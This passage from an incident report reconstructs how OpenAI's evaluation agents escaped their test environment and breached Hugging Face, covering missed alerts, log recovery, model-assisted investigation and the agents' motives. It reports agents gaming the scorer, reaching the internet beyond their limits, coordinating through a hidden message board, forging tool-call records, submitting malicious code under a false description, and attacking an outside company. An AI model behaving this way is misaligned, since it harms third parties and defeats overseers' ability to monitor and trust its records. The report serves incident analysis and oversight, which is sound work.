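| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this date |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's internal research network | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and the evaluation continues |
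| 4–7 July | Agents overload Artifactory, and OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its tests | OpenAI's responders find that an intruder had administrator access |
| 8–10 July | Agents get online again, start a new message board and find leaked Hugging Face credentials | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
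| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without naming an attacker | |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and finds the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | |

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, its responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Two weeks later, agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers.

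OpenAI says that when it repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board and did not see why communication between the agents mattered. The responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

Stopping the run in June might not have been enough. OpenAI replaced the compromised server, removed a shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws it knew about. But agents were online again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data started. The research model had been trained while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea of using Artifactory this way more obvious to the model, and repairing the server did not change that.

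Hugging Face had a similar problem with escalation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorted the company's security alerts and that the connection between several of them revealed the breach. According to TryHackMe, a security training site, the detection did not raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team, which delayed the response. About 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of production data, early on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action in the attack, on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

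Other signals were missing altogether because OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding agents that its staff used, not on research workloads like this one. It now plans to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what had happened and gives no false-alarm rate.

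A call to the security team also helps only if someone then acts, and on 27 June nobody did. OpenAI's new rule on pausing may therefore matter more than the better monitor. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

The attack is a poor example of harmful steps that all look innocent, because breaking into a server is suspicious in itself. The filters that might have blocked it were off. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a model the company offers customers for reviewing risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

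### About 17,600 recovered actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's longer report of 27 July, reconstructs the attack in detail. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its main figures: about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or about 163 actions an hour. Hugging Face recovered the actions from the attacker's own logs, which the agents had left on a code sandbox they used during the attack.

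Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but together they showed the agents which routes were open. A log of only the successful actions would have omitted most of the attack and made the agents' caution harder to see. One of the report's authors told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service carried a setting that only simulates the command.

The count covers only what Hugging Face could recover, and its first report mentioned tens of thousands of automated actions. The agents also sent traffic through Artifactory and a website screenshot service, so the sandbox's logs may not contain everything they did. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly says that stolen data may have left by another route even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no bulk copying.

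OpenAI held different records, from which it gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To test how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though the records had several weaknesses.

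| Weakness | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Resets of the agents' containers erased recent history | Most transcripts lack a small part of the run |
| Transcripts had no times for individual actions | The researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times |
| OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that hosted it | Agents could have changed or deleted messages beforehand, though the researchers think this unlikely |
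| Agents learned to disguise their tool calls | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries |

The false entries are the most serious weakness. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had run a different command. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' preparations for them were visible earlier in the transcripts, but the researchers couldn't rule out better-disguised ones. In the cases they found, the agent under observation, rather than the operator, had falsified the record. A second record would have been a reliable check only if the agents couldn't reach it, and some of them had already broken out of their containers.

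This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both can be true if those logs are different from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, or if OpenAI meant different runs.

### Models as investigators

Nobody could have read all this material unaided. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts.

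Hugging Face first sent its log to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker sending the same text. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company. It used the model to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, which it says took hours instead of days.

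Hugging Face advises defenders to test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. It did not conclude that providers should remove their safeguards. Providers could also give verified investigators access with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI did for Wijk and colleagues when its filters obstructed their work. This required OpenAI's cooperation, and a company under attack may not have time to ask for such access.

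Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search the transcripts, using about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, the model that summarised a run from the attack did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

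GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers found no sign that it lied to protect other agents, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Using a model from another company would have removed this conflict of interest, but not the ordinary errors.

### Matching two investigations

On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell that autonomous agents had attacked it, but not which model they ran on. It considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists many parallel actions, repeated actions and invented log entries among the signs of such an attack. These signs help distinguish software from people, but do not identify the software's owner. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

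OpenAI had transcripts of the attack but did not yet suspect a connection. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led it to discover the connection. These later attacks were not part of the break-in at Hugging Face.

While investigating it, OpenAI found an account on an outside storage service that agents had used for stolen data and attack tools. Its files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out.

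The matching credentials were not conclusive, because two intruders can steal the same credential. But Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its records. Together, the three matches made a coincidence very unlikely. Comparing the two companies' independent records was useful because Hugging Face's contained the details of the attack, while OpenAI's showed where it came from.

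Neither the storage account nor the server address identified an individual agent, and many runs had shared one Artifactory credential until July. Wijk and colleagues therefore matched messages to the transcripts in which agents wrote them. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its author.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show them how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had what they needed to submit. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. Hugging Face believes instead that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions,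 and OpenAI describes the attack in much the same way.

The agents attacked another company to get around such a check, but OpenAI had not built one into its version of the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Hugging Face's action log fits either motive, because an agent might download private test data to find answers or to study the scoring. The agents' reasoning is better evidence, though a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced it. The agents also had more than one reason. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped Hugging Face's servers might host the programs it had to attack. Others wanted to help their fellow agents, even though many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

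About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. One agent found working credentials and posted them, others reproduced its method for extracting data, and another became able to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A reviewer who read only one agent's run might see it use a credential without seeing where the credential came from. Hugging Face's account, by contrast, describes the hundreds of agents as a single attacker.

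The attack on Hugging Face had coordinators but no single leader. The agent that organised much of the earlier cheating was not a main coordinator of the attack. While it was active, it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The main coordinators of the attack all stopped running at about the same time, early on 12 July, along with many other agents. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but could not establish which one.

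Even the board's start time depends on how an investigator reads the record. OpenAI dates the first message after the server's repair to 16:01 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00, seven hours after the agent that wrote it discovered that it could create folders. The 16:01 entry may have been one of that agent's tests. Test folders and messages both appear in the server's log as new folders, so an investigator needs the folder's name or the agent's reasoning to tell them apart.

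### Responsibility and unanswered questions

It is clear from the logs that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but less clear which people should have stopped them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and it is still reviewing its procedures. Its report does not explain who had the authority to stop the run on 27 June or what they knew about the earlier internet access.

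The agreed scope of the outside investigation did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the public has only the company's own account of the decision to continue. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from API credits. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance, set the dates and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

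The full extent of the agents' activity is also uncertain. The Arabic news report *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة*, from El Balad, says that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have accessed their systems. OpenAI says that a notice does not mean private data was exposed. The security firm Asymmetric Security used public evidence to identify 55 organisations whose data the agents had accessed between March and September. Some records had been deleted or were inaccessible, so this evidence was not enough for the firm to rule out access to sensitive data.

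| Question | Evidence that helped answer it | Still disputed or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | About 17,600 actions recovered by Hugging Face; OpenAI's transcripts and the agents' messages | The total number of actions; whether any larger falsification escaped notice; the full extent of access elsewhere |
| Which system did it? | Credentials, a server address and a storage account that appeared in both companies' investigations; transcripts that identify the models | Details of the research model's training; whether other models played a small part |
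| Why? | The agents' reasoning and messages | Whether they mainly wanted test solutions, as Hugging Face believes, or information about the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues conclude |
| Who should have stopped it? | OpenAI's account of its alerts; Hugging Face's changes to its own alerting | Who decided to continue after 27 June, and why; any independent assessment of OpenAI's response |
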